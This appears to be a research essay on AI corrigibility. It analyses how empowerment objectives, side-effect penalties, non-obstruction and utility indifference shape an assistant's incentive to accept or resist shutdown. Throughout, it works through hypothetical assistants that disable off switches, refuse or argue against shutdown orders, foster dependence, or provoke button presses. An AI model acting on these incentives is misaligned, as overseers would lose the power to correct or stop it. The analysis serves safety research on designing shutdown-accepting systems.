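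If the assistant covered the button when the calculation predicts it should, this would show that ordinary training can teach an assistant to act on the incentive, but not that a language model serving real people would learn to do so. If the assistant left the button uncovered, training would most likely have failed to find the best policy, since the incentive follows from the objective itself. In a second version, the person could press the button mainly when the assistant gets in their way, so that a press usually prevents them from losing power. The assistant should then leave the button uncovered at press rates that would have led it to cover the button in the first version.

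## Counting the principal's power over the assistant

An assistant might stop guarding its off switch if its designers changed its objective to count how well the principal can steer the assistant, rather than what the principal can bring about in the world. A working off switch is one way to steer the assistant, so disabling it would lower the assistant's score. But permanent shutdown would also lower the score, because the principal could no longer steer the assistant.

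### Three quantities and a switch

Salge and Polani made an early proposal of this kind in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017). They considered a kill switch a crude safety measure, because a robot may be doing something vital when someone presses it, or may have to act to prevent harm. They wanted robots to follow more general guidelines, based on three channel capacities:

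- Robot empowerment runs from the robot's actions to what the robot later senses. It gives the robot a reason to protect itself.
- Human empowerment runs from the person's actions to what the person later senses. In one simulation, it leads a robot to step in front of a laser beam that blocks someone's way.
- Human-to-robot transfer empowerment runs from the person's actions to what the robot later senses. It is high when the person can affect the robot, either directly or because the robot reacts to them consistently.

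A robot can combine these in a weighted sum and take whichever action leads to the best-scoring next state.

In another of Salge and Polani's simulations, the robot shuts down whenever the person comes within a fixed distance, and its own empowerment there is zero. Transfer empowerment is slightly higher at the edge of this shutdown zone, because the person can step forward to stop the robot or step back to leave it running. Maximizing robot empowerment therefore moves the robot away from the person, while maximizing transfer empowerment moves it to where the person can stop it. Salge and Polani explain that control over something shared, such as the robot's position, is limited, so the robot loses control when the person gains it.

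Suppose a robot has 8 distinguishable actions, or 3 bits of its own empowerment, and the person presses an ordinary off switch with probability q. A press cancels the robot's action, so its empowerment falls to 3(1 − q) bits. The switch adds at most 1 bit each of transfer empowerment and human empowerment. If all three kinds of empowerment have equal weight, the robot keeps the switch if 3q is less than 2, so it tolerates a press probability of up to two in three. A robot with 1,024 actions has 10 bits of its own empowerment, so it tolerates only up to one in five (own calculation).

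This robot scores only the next state. If it also scored later states, a permanent shutdown would lower the score in three ways, because the person would lose both the robot's help and their influence over it, and the robot would lose all ability to act.

Salge and Polani describe a game in which a computer-controlled companion kept out of the player's line of fire because it treated all the player's actions, including shooting it, as equally likely. Christian Guckelsberger and colleagues reduced this avoidance by having the companion assume that the player would never do anything that destroyed all of the companion's empowerment. A robot that made the same assumption about its off switch would leave the switch alone, but only because it wrongly expected nobody to press it.

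Transfer empowerment has a further weakness. Salge and Polani note that it doesn't matter how the robot's reactions correspond to the person's actions, as long as they are consistent. A robot that sped up at "stop" and stopped at "go" would score as well as an obedient one. Salge and Polani suggest that people could learn the robot's habits and use them to direct it, but in an emergency there may be no time to learn them.

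### Corrigibility as the only goal

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose AI systems whose sole aim is to empower designated principals to guide, correct and control them. Such a system would accept shutdown, modification and new goals without resistance. It would also explain its reasoning and ask for advice before doing anything irreversible. It would protect itself only so that its principal could keep using it, and a shutdown command would immediately override that motive.

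The proposal builds on 2024 essays by Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Ram Potham also co-wrote the paper that discusses the pause and destroy buttons. Heitzig and Potham expect their objective to produce corrigibility as a by-product, whereas Potham and Harms make corrigibility the whole objective.

Harms explained why the AI should have a single goal in an interview Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025. He thinks earlier attempts to design an AI that accepts shutdown failed because the AI also had some task as a goal, which gave it a reason to keep running. Even a system that was 99% corrigible and 1% concerned with making paperclips might try to escape to make paperclips, and Harms says nobody knows which goal would determine its behavior.

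With this change, the assistant that raises its principal's outcomes from 4 to 64 would no longer value the extra 60 for their own sake, so losing them would not be a reason to stay on.

Potham and Harms illustrate the goal with short cases, written as instructions for a language model and marked as right or wrong behaviour. Several involve shutdown or damage:

- The principal orders the agent to shut itself off. The agent considers that it can't help the principal while it is off, and that someone may destroy, change or revive it. It is confident that the principal knows this, so it shuts down without protest.
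- The agent is painting a car when the order comes. It asks whether to stop immediately or put the paint away first.
- One of several principals orders a shutdown in order to change the agent's mind. The agent alerts the others and asks whether the person is sure. When the person insists, it obeys.
- A car speeds toward the agent. The agent hurries to the sidewalk, because damage would make it harder for the principal to correct it.

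In the first and last cases, the agent would become harder to correct if it stopped working. This is a reason to run from the car but not to refuse the shutdown order, because the order came from the principal. People make that distinction easily, but a designer still has to find an objective that leads the agent to make it.

In another case, some of the agent's principals tell it to stop taking orders from one of the others. The agent is supposed to refuse, because the excluded person would lose the power to correct it and hasn't agreed to this. Potham and Harms therefore accept that protecting future control can justify disobeying a command. They don't apply that reasoning to shutdown, although a permanent shutdown ends everyone's control over the agent.

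### How Harms measures power

Harms's 2024 formula measures how far a person's actions make the world fit their values. It imagines the principal acting on one set of values, v, and then on another, v′, and uses v to score both results:

Power = average of v(result of acting on v) − average of v(result of acting on v′)

Both sets of values come from a fixed distribution that favours simple values. The principal's true values are v′ in both halves of the formula, so the assistant can't earn credit by reading the principal's wishes directly and ignoring the principal's actions.

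Harms gives the example of a queen, Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the other dishes 5%. The table compares four kinds of servants. The wrong-dish servants bring broccoli when she orders pizza, pizza when she orders cake, and cake when she orders broccoli. That row and the channel capacities are this report's own calculations.

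| Servants | Average value to Alice | Harms's power | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the right dish 70% of the time | 44.5 | 31.2 | 0.40 bits |
| Always bring what she orders | 70 | 56.7 | 1.58 bits |
| Read her face and always bring her favourite | 80 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Always bring the wrong dish | −40.5 | −53.8 | 1.58 bits |

Unlike channel capacity, Harms's measure distinguishes obedient servants from consistently disobedient ones. It also assigns Alice no power when her servants satisfy her perfectly without listening to her. An assistant that had learned all her preferences and no longer needed her orders would therefore fail by this measure.

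The formula for power would not by itself deter the assistant from brainwashing its principal, because it draws values from a fixed distribution regardless of what the principal actually values. Harms therefore multiplies the power the assistant adds by a factor that shrinks if the principal's values drift from what they would have been if the assistant had done nothing. He acknowledges that this factor is too blunt, because it also discourages the assistant from teaching someone philosophy.

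Harms's assistant accepts shutdown when the principal has only one command left to give. Even if the assistant is almost certain that the principal wants it off, it waits for the order, because it could not carry out a different order after switching itself off. When the order to shut down comes, it obeys, because doing so makes the world fit the values that the order expresses.

### A dangerous minus sign

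Harms has since found a serious error in the formula. The subtracted term covers cases in which the principal's action matches their true values, so an assistant can increase its score by making the results terrible in those cases.

Suppose the principal is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee. The favourite drink is worth 1 to them, the other −1, and a poisoned well −10. An assistant that always serves the drink ordered gives the principal a power of 1. A second assistant serves the order only when it differs from what the principal wants, and poisons the well when they order what they want. By Harms's formula, the principal's power is then 5.5 (own calculation). Real people mostly order what they want, so the second assistant would almost always poison the well. It could respond to a sincere shutdown order just as destructively.

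Harms considered removing the subtracted term. Without it, however, the assistant would respond to an ambiguous order by acting on the most typical values, and it might accumulate power until the principal clarified the order. He now advises keeping the formula only as a cautionary tale, though he still regards corrigibility as a promising sole target. Potham and Harms had cited the formula in their plans for reinforcement learning, so that part of their research programme needs a new measure.

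Potham and Harms suggest that a nearly corrigible system would help people make it more corrigible. But Harms now warns that a system can behave almost correctly and still need a completely different design to improve further. He also expects developers to stop finding faults while real ones remain, unless they have a much better theory of how artificial minds work.

### One refusal for many later commands

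A better formula would still have to account for future commands. Suppose the principal gives one command per step, and the assistant scores 1 for each command it obeys, with a discount factor of 0.99. The principal orders a permanent shutdown. If the assistant obeys, it scores 1 and nothing afterwards. If it refuses, it scores 0 now but can earn a discounted total of 99 by obeying later commands. Even if nine in ten of those later commands repeated the shutdown order and it refused them all, it would still earn 9.9 (own calculation), so an assistant designed to maximize the principal's control could score higher by disobeying most of the principal's commands than by shutting down.

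Measuring control in bits leads to the same problem. Suppose the principal can give 64 commands, one of which is permanent shutdown. If the assistant ignores the shutdown command, 63 remain, so the ability to stop it adds only 0.023 bits of control. But a shutdown reduces the principal's control over the assistant to zero, a loss of 5.98 bits. By the earlier condition for permanent shutdown, the assistant accepts this command only if it expects to receive it less than about once in 26,000 steps (own calculation).

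The original assistant's limit was about once in 17,700 steps, so the new objective slightly increases resistance. After a shutdown, a capable principal keeps some power over the world, but even a very capable one can't control an assistant that no longer runs. A replacement helps only if the objective also counts control over the replacement.

Harms noticed this problem when he extended his own measure to many time steps. If the assistant shuts down early, the principal has no obedient assistant later. Learning more about the principal wouldn't change this reasoning, because the measure assigns random values to the principal at each later step. The assistant would therefore stay available even for commands it knew the principal would never give.

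### Control at the present moment

To fix this, Harms would have the assistant give most weight to the principal's current control. With 64 commands, an assistant that would obey all of them gives the principal 6 bits of control now, and one that would obey all but the shutdown command gives 5.98. If only the present counts, the obedient assistant scores higher, no matter how many later commands the shutdown prevents.

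A designer could also give later steps a little weight. The table shows how quickly the assistant's tolerance for a permanent shutdown falls as it looks further ahead (own calculation).

| Discount factor (γ) | Weight on control ten steps ahead | Accepts shutdown if ordered less than about once in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Any frequency |
| 0.1 | Almost none | 29 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 263 steps |
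| 0.9 | 35% | 2,370 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 26,000 steps |

With γ = 0, the assistant cares only about the principal's control at this instant, so it has no reason to prepare for later corrections unless someone tells it to. It would not learn English so that its principal could correct it in words, or remove a rusty nail because an injured principal might be unable to correct it, as agents do in two of Potham and Harms's cases. It also would not run from the speeding car to protect control that the principal will want later.

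Harms's version allows more foresight than the table suggests. It gives priority to the principal's present command, but that command can concern the distant future. An assistant told to build a bridge could plan years ahead, because the present principal wants a finished bridge. It would still stop if the principal later told it to, because that would then be the present command.

However, planning for a command can give the assistant a new reason to interfere with the switch. Suppose the principal orders paperclips at noon, and the assistant predicts that at one o'clock the principal will order it to stop. An assistant that serves only the principal as of noon could disable the switch before one o'clock, or alter itself so that it would ignore the second order.

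Harms replies that this depends on what the assistant can infer about the principal's values from the noon order. Most people who ask for paperclips also want to be able to change their minds, and an assistant that understood this would leave the switch working. He concedes that there would be a problem if almost everyone who gave the order cared only about paperclips. For example, suppose disabling the switch would make someone who wants only paperclips 1 unit better off and leave everyone else 10 units worse off. The assistant would then disable it if it thought the principal was more than about 91% likely to want only paperclips (own calculation). Harms's preference for simple values probably makes this more likely, because wanting only paperclips is simpler than wanting paperclips and the ability to change one's mind.

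### What a single refusal costs

Defenders of the proposal can answer that when an assistant refuses a command, the principal loses much more than that one command. In one of Potham and Harms's cases, the principal tells an agent to draw cats. Giving commands is part of the principal's ability to correct the agent, although the agent might reason that cat pictures have nothing to do with that ability. Potham and Harms write that failing to obey "even just once" would effectively disempower the principal.

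This is plausible as a description of control. Someone whose brakes once failed wouldn't say that they still controlled the car 99% of the time. But the strength of the reply depends on how much control a refusal destroys. In the example with one command per step, obeying the later commands is worth 99 points if a refusal doesn't reduce their value. If each later command counted only half as much, the total would be 49.5, still far more than the 1 point for shutting down. Shutting down scores higher only if a refusal destroys about 99% of the value of later control (own calculation).

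A designer could require this by counting the principal's control as zero if the assistant would refuse even one command. The assistant could then gain nothing by refusing to shut down. But this rule comes close to ranking obedience above the objective, which is a different kind of fix. It would also need exceptions, because Potham and Harms recommend technical limits on certain harmful actions, whatever the principal commands.

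Even with this rule, the assistant would gain by talking the principal out of a shutdown. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of a shutdown order at each step, its expected total is about half what it would be without such orders (own calculation). Potham and Harms rule out manipulation and deception, but the rule about refusals alone does not.

A second defence is that a switched-off system may still be under its principal's control. People often stop a machine to repair it, and may be able to change it more freely while it is off. If the principal can restart the assistant in any of 64 versions, a designer could count that choice as 6 bits, the same as the 64 commands. Shutdown would then not reduce the principal's measured empowerment, so the assistant would have no reason to resist it. This works well for maintenance, but doesn't cover a principal who wants to destroy the assistant and never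 replace it.

The most far-reaching reply is that a corrigible system shouldn't add up future control at all. Potham and Harms say that reasoning about specific long-term consequences is usually a sign that an agent is not corrigible. In one example, the agent could secretly drug its principal to stop them drinking, which would make them better able to correct the agent. It decides against this partly because doing so might shift power from the principal to the agent. Harms would rather train a system on carefully chosen examples like this one than have it maximize a formula, because he trusts people to recognize bad behaviour in a concrete case more than he trusts any equation.

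A system that had learned obedience in this way would not have the incentive calculated here. But its willingness to shut down would depend on what it had learned from the examples, and the argument for a single goal would no longer guarantee that willingness. According to the page for Wiblin's interview, essentially no empirical work had followed Harms's proposal, with no benchmarks or training runs. Harms called the project "extremely dangerous" and said he did not recommend it, though he thought it worth investigating.

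A useful test would be to give the same shutdown order at different points in a long job. An assistant that scored one point for each command it obeyed would refuse the order if 100 commands were still to come, but obey it if none were. An assistant that had learned to obey should shut down either way, even if it knew exactly how many commands it would miss.

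## Measuring the principal's options against a world without the assistant

An assistant has much less reason to resist shutdown if its objective counts only what the principal could do without it, because shutdown doesn't immediately change that. A simpler safeguard, such as a rule that the principal's power must never fall, would require the assistant to prevent shutdown, because shutdown reduces that power.

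### A rule that power must never fall

Heitzig and Potham mention rules of this kind as an alternative to maximizing power. The assistant would pursue some other aim, such as helping with the principal's current task, but could take only actions that keep the principal's power from declining. In one version, an action is allowed if the expected future is at least as good as one in which power stays at its current level. They warn that such rules can make the assistant's problem impossible to solve.

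Suppose the principal has 6 bits of power with the assistant running, plus 1 bit for a working off switch. If they press it, they have 2 bits from then on. Any chance of a press makes the expected future worse than a steady 7 bits, so the assistant is not allowed to leave the switch alone. It is not allowed to disable the switch either, because that would reduce the principal's power to 6 bits. Unless it can increase their power in some other way, it must keep the switch working and make sure the principal never presses it (own calculation). If a working switch added no power, the rule would permit disabling it and forbid leaving it alone. An assistant that maximized the sum of bits instead would tolerate a press about once in 396 steps.

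Researchers found a related problem when they tried to stop AI agents from causing side effects. One approach subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward according to how far the world has moved from a baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines:

- the state in which the agent started
- the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start
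- the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing at the latest step, called the stepwise inaction baseline

One test of the starting-state baseline used a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carried a dish toward a hungry customer. The agent could reach its own goal just as quickly without touching the dish. But when it was penalized for either reducing or changing what could still happen, it took the dish off the belt to prevent the customer from eating the sushi, which would have been irreversible. Under the two inaction baselines, the agent left the dish alone, because the customer would have eaten the sushi even if the agent had done nothing.

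In a separate test with an off switch, however, the agent with starting-state penalties did not disable the switch. Krakovna and colleagues think this was probably because disabling it was irreversible. The simulation also ended at shutdown, so no further penalties followed. A rule about the principal's power has to include what happens after shutdown, because the principal is still there.

### What the principal could do alone

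The designer could instead use x, the power the principal would have if someone switched the assistant off now. In the running example, x is 2 bits before and after a press. An assistant that maximized x would have a reason to leave the principal with lasting skills and tools. For example, it could raise x by wedging a door open or giving the principal a key, but not by holding the door open itself.

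The assistant could go on raising x for as long as it ran, though, so shutdown would still cost it something. Suppose its teaching adds g bits to x at each step, and x stays where it is after shutdown. The discounted totals are

Shutdown now: x / (1 − γ)

No shutdown: x / (1 − γ) + γg / (1 − γ)²

With x = 2, γ = 0.99 and teaching that adds 1 bit every 100 steps, these totals are 200 and 299 bits. Shutdown therefore lowers the total by 99 bits, compared with 400 bits for an assistant that counts the power the principal has with its help (own calculation).

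This is a smaller loss, but nothing offsets it. The measure assumes that the assistant is already off, so being able to switch it off adds nothing to x, and b, the value of having the switch, is zero. If disabling the switch has no downside and the assistant expects to go on teaching, it will disable the switch if there is even a tiny chance of a press.

If the assistant eventually runs out of things to teach, its incentive to resist shutdown is strongest at the start, when the principal has learned least, and then fades. Suppose the assistant could eventually raise x from 2 bits to 6 and closes 1% of the remaining gap at each step. The loss from a press would be 199 bits at the start, half that once the gap had halved, and almost nothing near the end (own calculation).

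Rewarding the assistant for the difference it makes to the principal's power would reward dependence. That difference is y − x, where y is the principal's power with the assistant running and x is their power without it. It grows when the principal forgets how to do things alone, because x falls.

To avoid this, the designer could compare the principal's power with what it would have been if the assistant had never run. That baseline would not fall if the principal forgot things. But the assistant would have to estimate how someone's life would have gone without it, which becomes harder every year. This baseline can also cause what Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In one of their simulations, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then put the vase back so that it would break, as it would have if the agent had done nothing.

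### Using the baseline as a limit

The remaining incentive comes from maximizing x, so a designer could instead let the assistant act freely as long as it leaves x no lower than if it had stayed idle. Pressing the shutdown button makes the assistant idle, so a press cannot break this rule. The assistant gains nothing by teaching more than the rule requires, so stopping the teaching does not make it worse off.

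This rule makes the assistant a less active helper, because an assistant that never does anything also satisfies it. The robot in Heitzig and Potham's gridworld fetched a key and unlocked a door for someone, but a robot with only this rule would have no reason to do so.

The designer could give the assistant a task to carry out within the limit, but the task might bring back the coffee robot's motive for self-preservation. The limit on x removes the incentive that came from empowerment, but it would not stop the assistant from disabling its switch, because x describes what the principal could do with the assistant off, whether or not anyone can turn it off.

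A limit on total power can also miss harm to particular options. Krakovna and colleagues point out that empowerment may stay the same when an agent makes one state unreachable and another reachable. Suppose the principal can visit any of four friends on their own, and the assistant makes one friend unreachable but a shop reachable. The principal can still reach four places, so their empowerment is still 2 bits. To notice the loss, the assistant would have to check each goal separately.

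### Penalties for changing what is attainable

Relative reachability, the penalty that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, makes this kind of check. The reachability of a state g is the expected value of γᵣⁿ, where n is the number of steps the agent needs to reach g if it takes the best route and γᵣ is a discount factor. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

Penalty = average over g of max(R(baseline; g) − R(now; g), 0)

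R(now; g) is the reachability of g from the present state. The maximum with zero means that losses count and gains don't.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, extended the idea from states to arbitrary reward functions. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a main task and a set of auxiliary goals. Qᵢ(a) is the total discounted reward the agent could earn on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent maximizes

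Reward(a) − λ × [sum over i of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(idle)|] / [sum over i of Qᵢ(idle)]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The auxiliary goals need not include what the designers want. In the experiments they were random, and just five of them were enough to produce cautious behaviour in a gridworld.

Turner and colleagues made this penalty count gains as well as losses, partly to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent will be shut down if it does nothing. By hiding, it can pursue more goals than it could after shutdown. A penalty for losses alone would ignore that gain, but a penalty for any change discourages hiding. In the off-switch test by Krakovna and colleagues, which used inaction since the start as the baseline, agents disabled the switch when the penalty covered only losses in reachability or attainable utility, but not when it covered all changes. The result did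 not carry over to another simulation, in which interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

Heitzig and Potham note that both penalties measure what the agent can do. They could also measure what the principal can do, but then a penalty that counts gains would penalize the assistant for helping. Suppose there are 65 possible goals, one of which is for the assistant to be off. The principal can attain 4 of the other 64 alone and all 64 with help. The table gives the average change per goal compared with an assistant that stays idle from now on, ignoring delays and mistakes (own calculation).

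| Assistant's action | Penalty for losses only | Penalty for any change |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one of the principal's 4 goals with another | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| Make 60 more goals attainable | 0 | 0.92 |
| Disable the switch when the principal is about to press it | 0.015 | 0.94 |

If the penalty counts only losses, disabling the switch is no worse than taking away a single ordinary option, and a modest reward for the assistant's task could outweigh the penalty. If it counts any change, the assistant has a strong reason not to disable the switch but almost as strong a reason not to help. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing all differences can impede desirable change more than penalizing decreases does. Turner and colleagues found that their agent never completed a task that ended the episode when λ was above 1, because finishing brought a reward of 1 and a penalty of λ.

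Delayed effects can also weaken the penalty. Turner and colleagues tested a gridworld in which the agent had two steps to disable its off switch before shutdown. The version that learned without a model of the world disabled the switch. It compared disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step, and the two options seemed nearly equivalent because it could still disable the switch at the next step. For an auxiliary goal of staying on, the penalty was 1 when it should have been 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the experiment's γ of 0.996 (own calculation). Turner and colleagues suggest correcting this by using a model to predict what would happen if the agent stayed idle for several steps.

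### Non-obstruction

In 2020 Alexander Turner proposed a test that places no limit on how much an assistant may help. An assistant is non-obstructive for a set of goals if, for every goal g in the set,

V(g, assistant on) ≥ V(g, assistant off)

V is how well the person would do if they had a given goal and acted on it. Compared with a world without the assistant, the assistant is allowed to make the person better off for some goals, but not worse off for any.

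Whether this test protects the off switch depends on which goals it includes. If it includes only the 64 ordinary goals, an assistant that has disabled its switch can pass, because the principal can still attain all 64, compared with 4 if the assistant were off. If the test also includes the goal that the assistant be off, the assistant fails. A penalty would give this goal only one sixty-fifth of the total weight, but failing on one goal is enough to fail this test (own calculation).

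Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove a more general result. In their model, an AI system acts, the human may then ask it to shut down, and the system decides whether to comply. Two of their definitions matter here:

- A system is obedient if it is certain to shut down properly whenever the human asks, including in situations that don't normally arise.
- A human is vigilant if they ask for shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, they should expect to be worse off if the system continues.

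They prove that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in the human's values and behaviour that preserves vigilance. If the human is vigilant and the system obeys, it keeps running only when the human can expect to do at least as well as with it off. Conversely, if the system would disobey in some situation, one can imagine a human whom that disobedience would harm to an arbitrarily large degree. That human would be better off with the system shut down, so the system does not meet the non-obstruction condition.

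The proof relies on considering all such changes in values. A system that serves the human's present values may still do worse than shutdown if those values change. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite, so it shuts down exactly when the user's real values call for it. But if the user cared only about being obeyed, the chatbot would give them a utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutdown.

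Non-obstruction doesn't prevent an assistant from making itself indispensable. If the principal forgets how to attain three of the four goals they once managed alone, the assistant has to outperform the unaided principal on only one goal instead of four. A vigilant principal might also stop asking for shutdown, because they would be worse off without the assistant. Carey and Everitt therefore propose a stricter standard, shutdown instructability, which also requires that the system can always be shut down without harm.

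Against a baseline in which the assistant had never run, this forgetting would count as a loss, but using that baseline could again give the assistant an incentive to resist shutdown. Once the principal has forgotten the three goals, shutdown leaves them worse off than if they had never had the assistant. A rule against leaving them worse off would then require the assistant to prevent shutdown, even though the assistant had caused the dependence.

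### Assuming that the assistant will fail

Another way to discourage dependence is to have the assistant assume that it will break down, as Heitzig and Potham propose. They want the assumed chance of a breakdown at each step, δ, to exceed 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, δ must be above 1%. At 1%, about half of the assistant's discounted future falls after the breakdown, so it gives the principal's life without it about as much weight as their life with it. At 5%, the share rises to 83%, and one bit that the principal could use only after the breakdown is worth almost as much as 5 bits of help that end with the assistant (own calculation).

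This gives the assistant an objective between the original one and the baseline x. At δ = 0, it assumes its help will continue. As δ approaches 100%, it plans almost entirely for a principal who will be on their own from the next step. Unlike an assistant that simply maximizes x, it then expects few further steps of teaching that a press could interrupt.

The assumption also makes long projects less attractive. At δ = 5%, the assistant assumes it has only a 36% chance of surviving 20 steps (own calculation). It might avoid opening a wall to repair a pipe, because the principal could be left with a hole. This caution is useful if assistants fail often, but otherwise the principal loses help they could have had.

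Heitzig and Potham also suggest that the assistant assume a small chance of turning into an agent that acts at random or tries to minimize human power. They model the hostile case by reversing the sign of power while the assistant is hostile, then reversing the sign of the resulting long-term score when the sound assistant evaluates that future.

The second reversal doesn't restore the right score. With γ = 0.99, η = 1 and a single principal with ξ = 1, a steady P bits of power has a long-term score of P − 6.6. The two reversals change this to P + 6.6, so a hostile future in which the principal has 0 bits gets the same score as a sound one with 13.3 bits (own calculation). The designer can avoid this error by using the reversed score only to predict what the hostile assistant would do, and scoring the consequences normally.

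Heitzig and Potham do not rework their result about the pause and destroy buttons under either assumption. The table does so for a single permanent off switch worth 1 bit, with γ = 0.99 and the penalty from their objective at ξη = 1 (own calculation). It shows how rarely a sound assistant's switch must be pressed for the assistant to leave it enabled. The principal has 6 bits with a sound assistant, 2 with it off and 0 with a hostile one. If the switch still works once the assistant turns hostile, the principal presses it one step later.

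| Assumption about failure | Plain sum of bits | Penalty for low power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 396 | 1 in 2,970 |
| 5% chance per step of stopping for good | 1 in 63 | 1 in 474 |
| 0.1% chance per step of turning hostile and disabling the switch | 1 in 342 | 1 in 1,844 |
| 0.1% chance per step of turning hostile, but unable to disable the switch | 1 in 286 | 1 in 177 |

Each assumption makes the assistant more tolerant of shutdown, but none removes the limit. A switch that even a hostile assistant cannot disable gives the largest improvement under the penalty. If the sound assistant expects few enough presses, it has a reason to install such a switch to protect against its later self. An ordinary switch helps much less, because a hostile assistant would disable it before the principal could react.

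Raising the assumed chance of hostility can remove the incentive to resist shutdown, but the assistant's objective then favors being off from the start. Under the penalty, this happens once the assumed chance exceeds about 1 in 317 per step. For a plain sum, the threshold is about 1 in 50 (own calculation). Turner and colleagues want an agent to accept shutdown without having an incentive to shut itself down, and assuming a high chance of hostility doesn't achieve that.

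The designer would also have to stop the assistant from revising the assumption. If the chance of turning hostile were 0.1% per step, an assistant would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of running for 10,000 steps without turning hostile (own calculation). An assistant that learned from its own record would conclude that the assumed rate was too high, and its tolerance for shutdown would fall back toward what it was without the assumption.

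## Putting obedience to shutdown ahead of empowerment

A designer can also leave the empowerment objective unchanged and add a rule about shutdown. The assistant still tries to raise its principal's power from 2 bits to 6, but the rule either cancels the loss from shutdown or stops the assistant from acting on it.

### Crediting the assistant with what shutdown costs

The simplest rule rewards the assistant for shutting down. With γ = 0.99, shutdown lowers the principal's total from 600 bits to 200, so a reward of 400 makes up the difference. But a fixed reward matches the loss only while the value of the assistant's help stays the same. If an upgrade raises the principal's power to 10 bits, shutdown lowers the total by 800, and the assistant again has a reason to resist. If its help later becomes worth only 3 bits, shutdown lowers the total by 300, and the assistant gains 100 by getting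 someone to press the button (own calculation).

Utility indifference, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, recalculates the payment as circumstances change. Soares and colleagues write it with two utility functions, a normal one, N, and one that rewards shutting down, S:

U = N if nobody presses the button

U = S + f if somebody presses it, where f = E[N | no press] − E[S | press]

The correction f adds the value the assistant would have expected if the switch had not been pressed and subtracts the value it expects from shutdown. If S is the principal's power after shutdown, f is 4 bits per step in the running example, and the assistant scores 6 bits per step whether or not it is running. The loss d then becomes zero in the earlier condition for permanent shutdown, b > γqd/(1 − γ), so the assistant leaves the switch alone if having it is worth anything (own calculation).

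Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will not accept even a small loss to make a press more or less likely, or to keep the shutdown mechanism working. They imagine an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines stop when someone presses the button takes any extra effort, the agent leaves that feature out, because the correction f compensates it in advance for whatever goes wrong after a press.

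An empowering assistant does slightly better, because its objective counts the switch as one of the principal's options. If that option adds 0.022 bits of empowerment, the assistant will give up as much as 0.022 bits per step to maintain it. If maintenance reduces empowerment by 0.03 bits, the assistant lets the switch break (own calculation).

The correction also rewards the assistant for getting the button pressed after bad luck. Suppose a project is equally likely to leave the principal with 8 bits or 4, an average of 6. The assistant could build a device that presses the button whenever the project goes badly. The button would then go unpressed only when the principal has 8 bits, so f would raise the assistant's score to 8 in both cases. The principal's actual average would fall to 5, because half the time they would have 2 bits and no assistant (own calculation). Soares and colleagues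 warn that an agent that can't reach its own button might commit itself to acting destructively after a disappointment, so that people would press it.

Carey and Everitt analyse a variant called causal indifference, which removes part of this problem. The assistant scores each plan in two imagined worlds, one where somebody outside its control presses the button and one where nobody does. It can't improve its score by changing how likely a press is, but it has to be ready for one. If maintaining the switch reduces empowerment by 0.03 bits per step, or a discounted total of 3 bits at γ = 0.99, the assistant will still maintain it as long as the penalty for failing to shut down exceeds 3 bits (own calculation). It still has no reason to tell the principal anything that would help them decide whether to press the button.

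### Why a finite bonus may be too small

Another approach rewards obedience with a bonus larger than any gain from disobeying. In the running example, ignoring a permanent shutdown order preserves up to 396 bits of later power, so a bonus of 400 is enough. At γ = 0.999, ignoring the order would preserve up to 3,996 bits, so the same bonus would be far too small (own calculation).

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) makes this argument by counting tasks instead of time steps. An assistant that ignores the shutdown order can go on to complete more tasks, and the value of those tasks eventually exceeds any finite bonus for obeying. An infinite bonus doesn't work either. Infinity plus 2 equals infinity plus 6, so an obedient assistant would have no way to choose between helping a little and helping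 a lot.

One proposal is a lexicographic ranking, which works like alphabetical order. The assistant compares two actions on obedience first and considers empowerment only if they tie. Each result can be written as a pair, with 1 for obeying or 0 for disobeying, followed by the bits of empowerment. Then (1, 2) beats (0, 6), and it would also beat (0, 6,000,000). Between two obedient actions, (1, 6) beats (1, 2), so the assistant still helps. Such a ranking is called non-Archimedean because no number of bits, however large, can make up for disobeying.

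Putting obedience to shutdown first is the third of three features that Benavoli and colleagues consider necessary. The first is uncertainty about what people want, because a robot without it will bypass a human who makes mistakes. The second is room for incomplete preferences, since a person may be unable to rank two options. Developers often train language models on forced choices between two answers. Someone who can't compare privacy with convenience may then choose one today and the other tomorrow. A robot without uncertainty would treat this change as an error and stop deferring, even if the person is perfectly rational.

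An empowering assistant doesn't learn preferences, so the first two features matter less for it. Benavoli and colleagues' case for the third is strong when the possible gains from disobedience are unlimited, but a discount factor below 1 and a cap on power limit those gains. If power can't exceed 10 bits, a permanent shutdown at γ = 0.99 loses at most 990 bits, so a bonus of 1,000 would be enough (own calculation). The designer would have to be sure of both the cap and the discount factor, which is a good practical reason to prefer a ranking.

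Benavoli and colleagues also recommend building the ranking in by hand. If the training data don't record whether the person had asked for shutdown, a robot learns only which answer was more common, so it will always prefer to be off or always prefer to stay on.

A strict ranking causes a problem when the assistant is uncertain. Suppose one more test of the off switch would reduce the chance of a failed shutdown from one in a million to one in two million. That improvement outranks any number of bits of empowerment, so the assistant runs the test. It could keep running tests for the same reason, even if the principal is left with only 2 bits. Soares and colleagues raised the same worry about agents that preserve their shutdown behaviour "at all costs". A designer could treat all failure rates below some threshold as equal, but the assistant could then accept a slightly higher risk of failure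 to gain bits.

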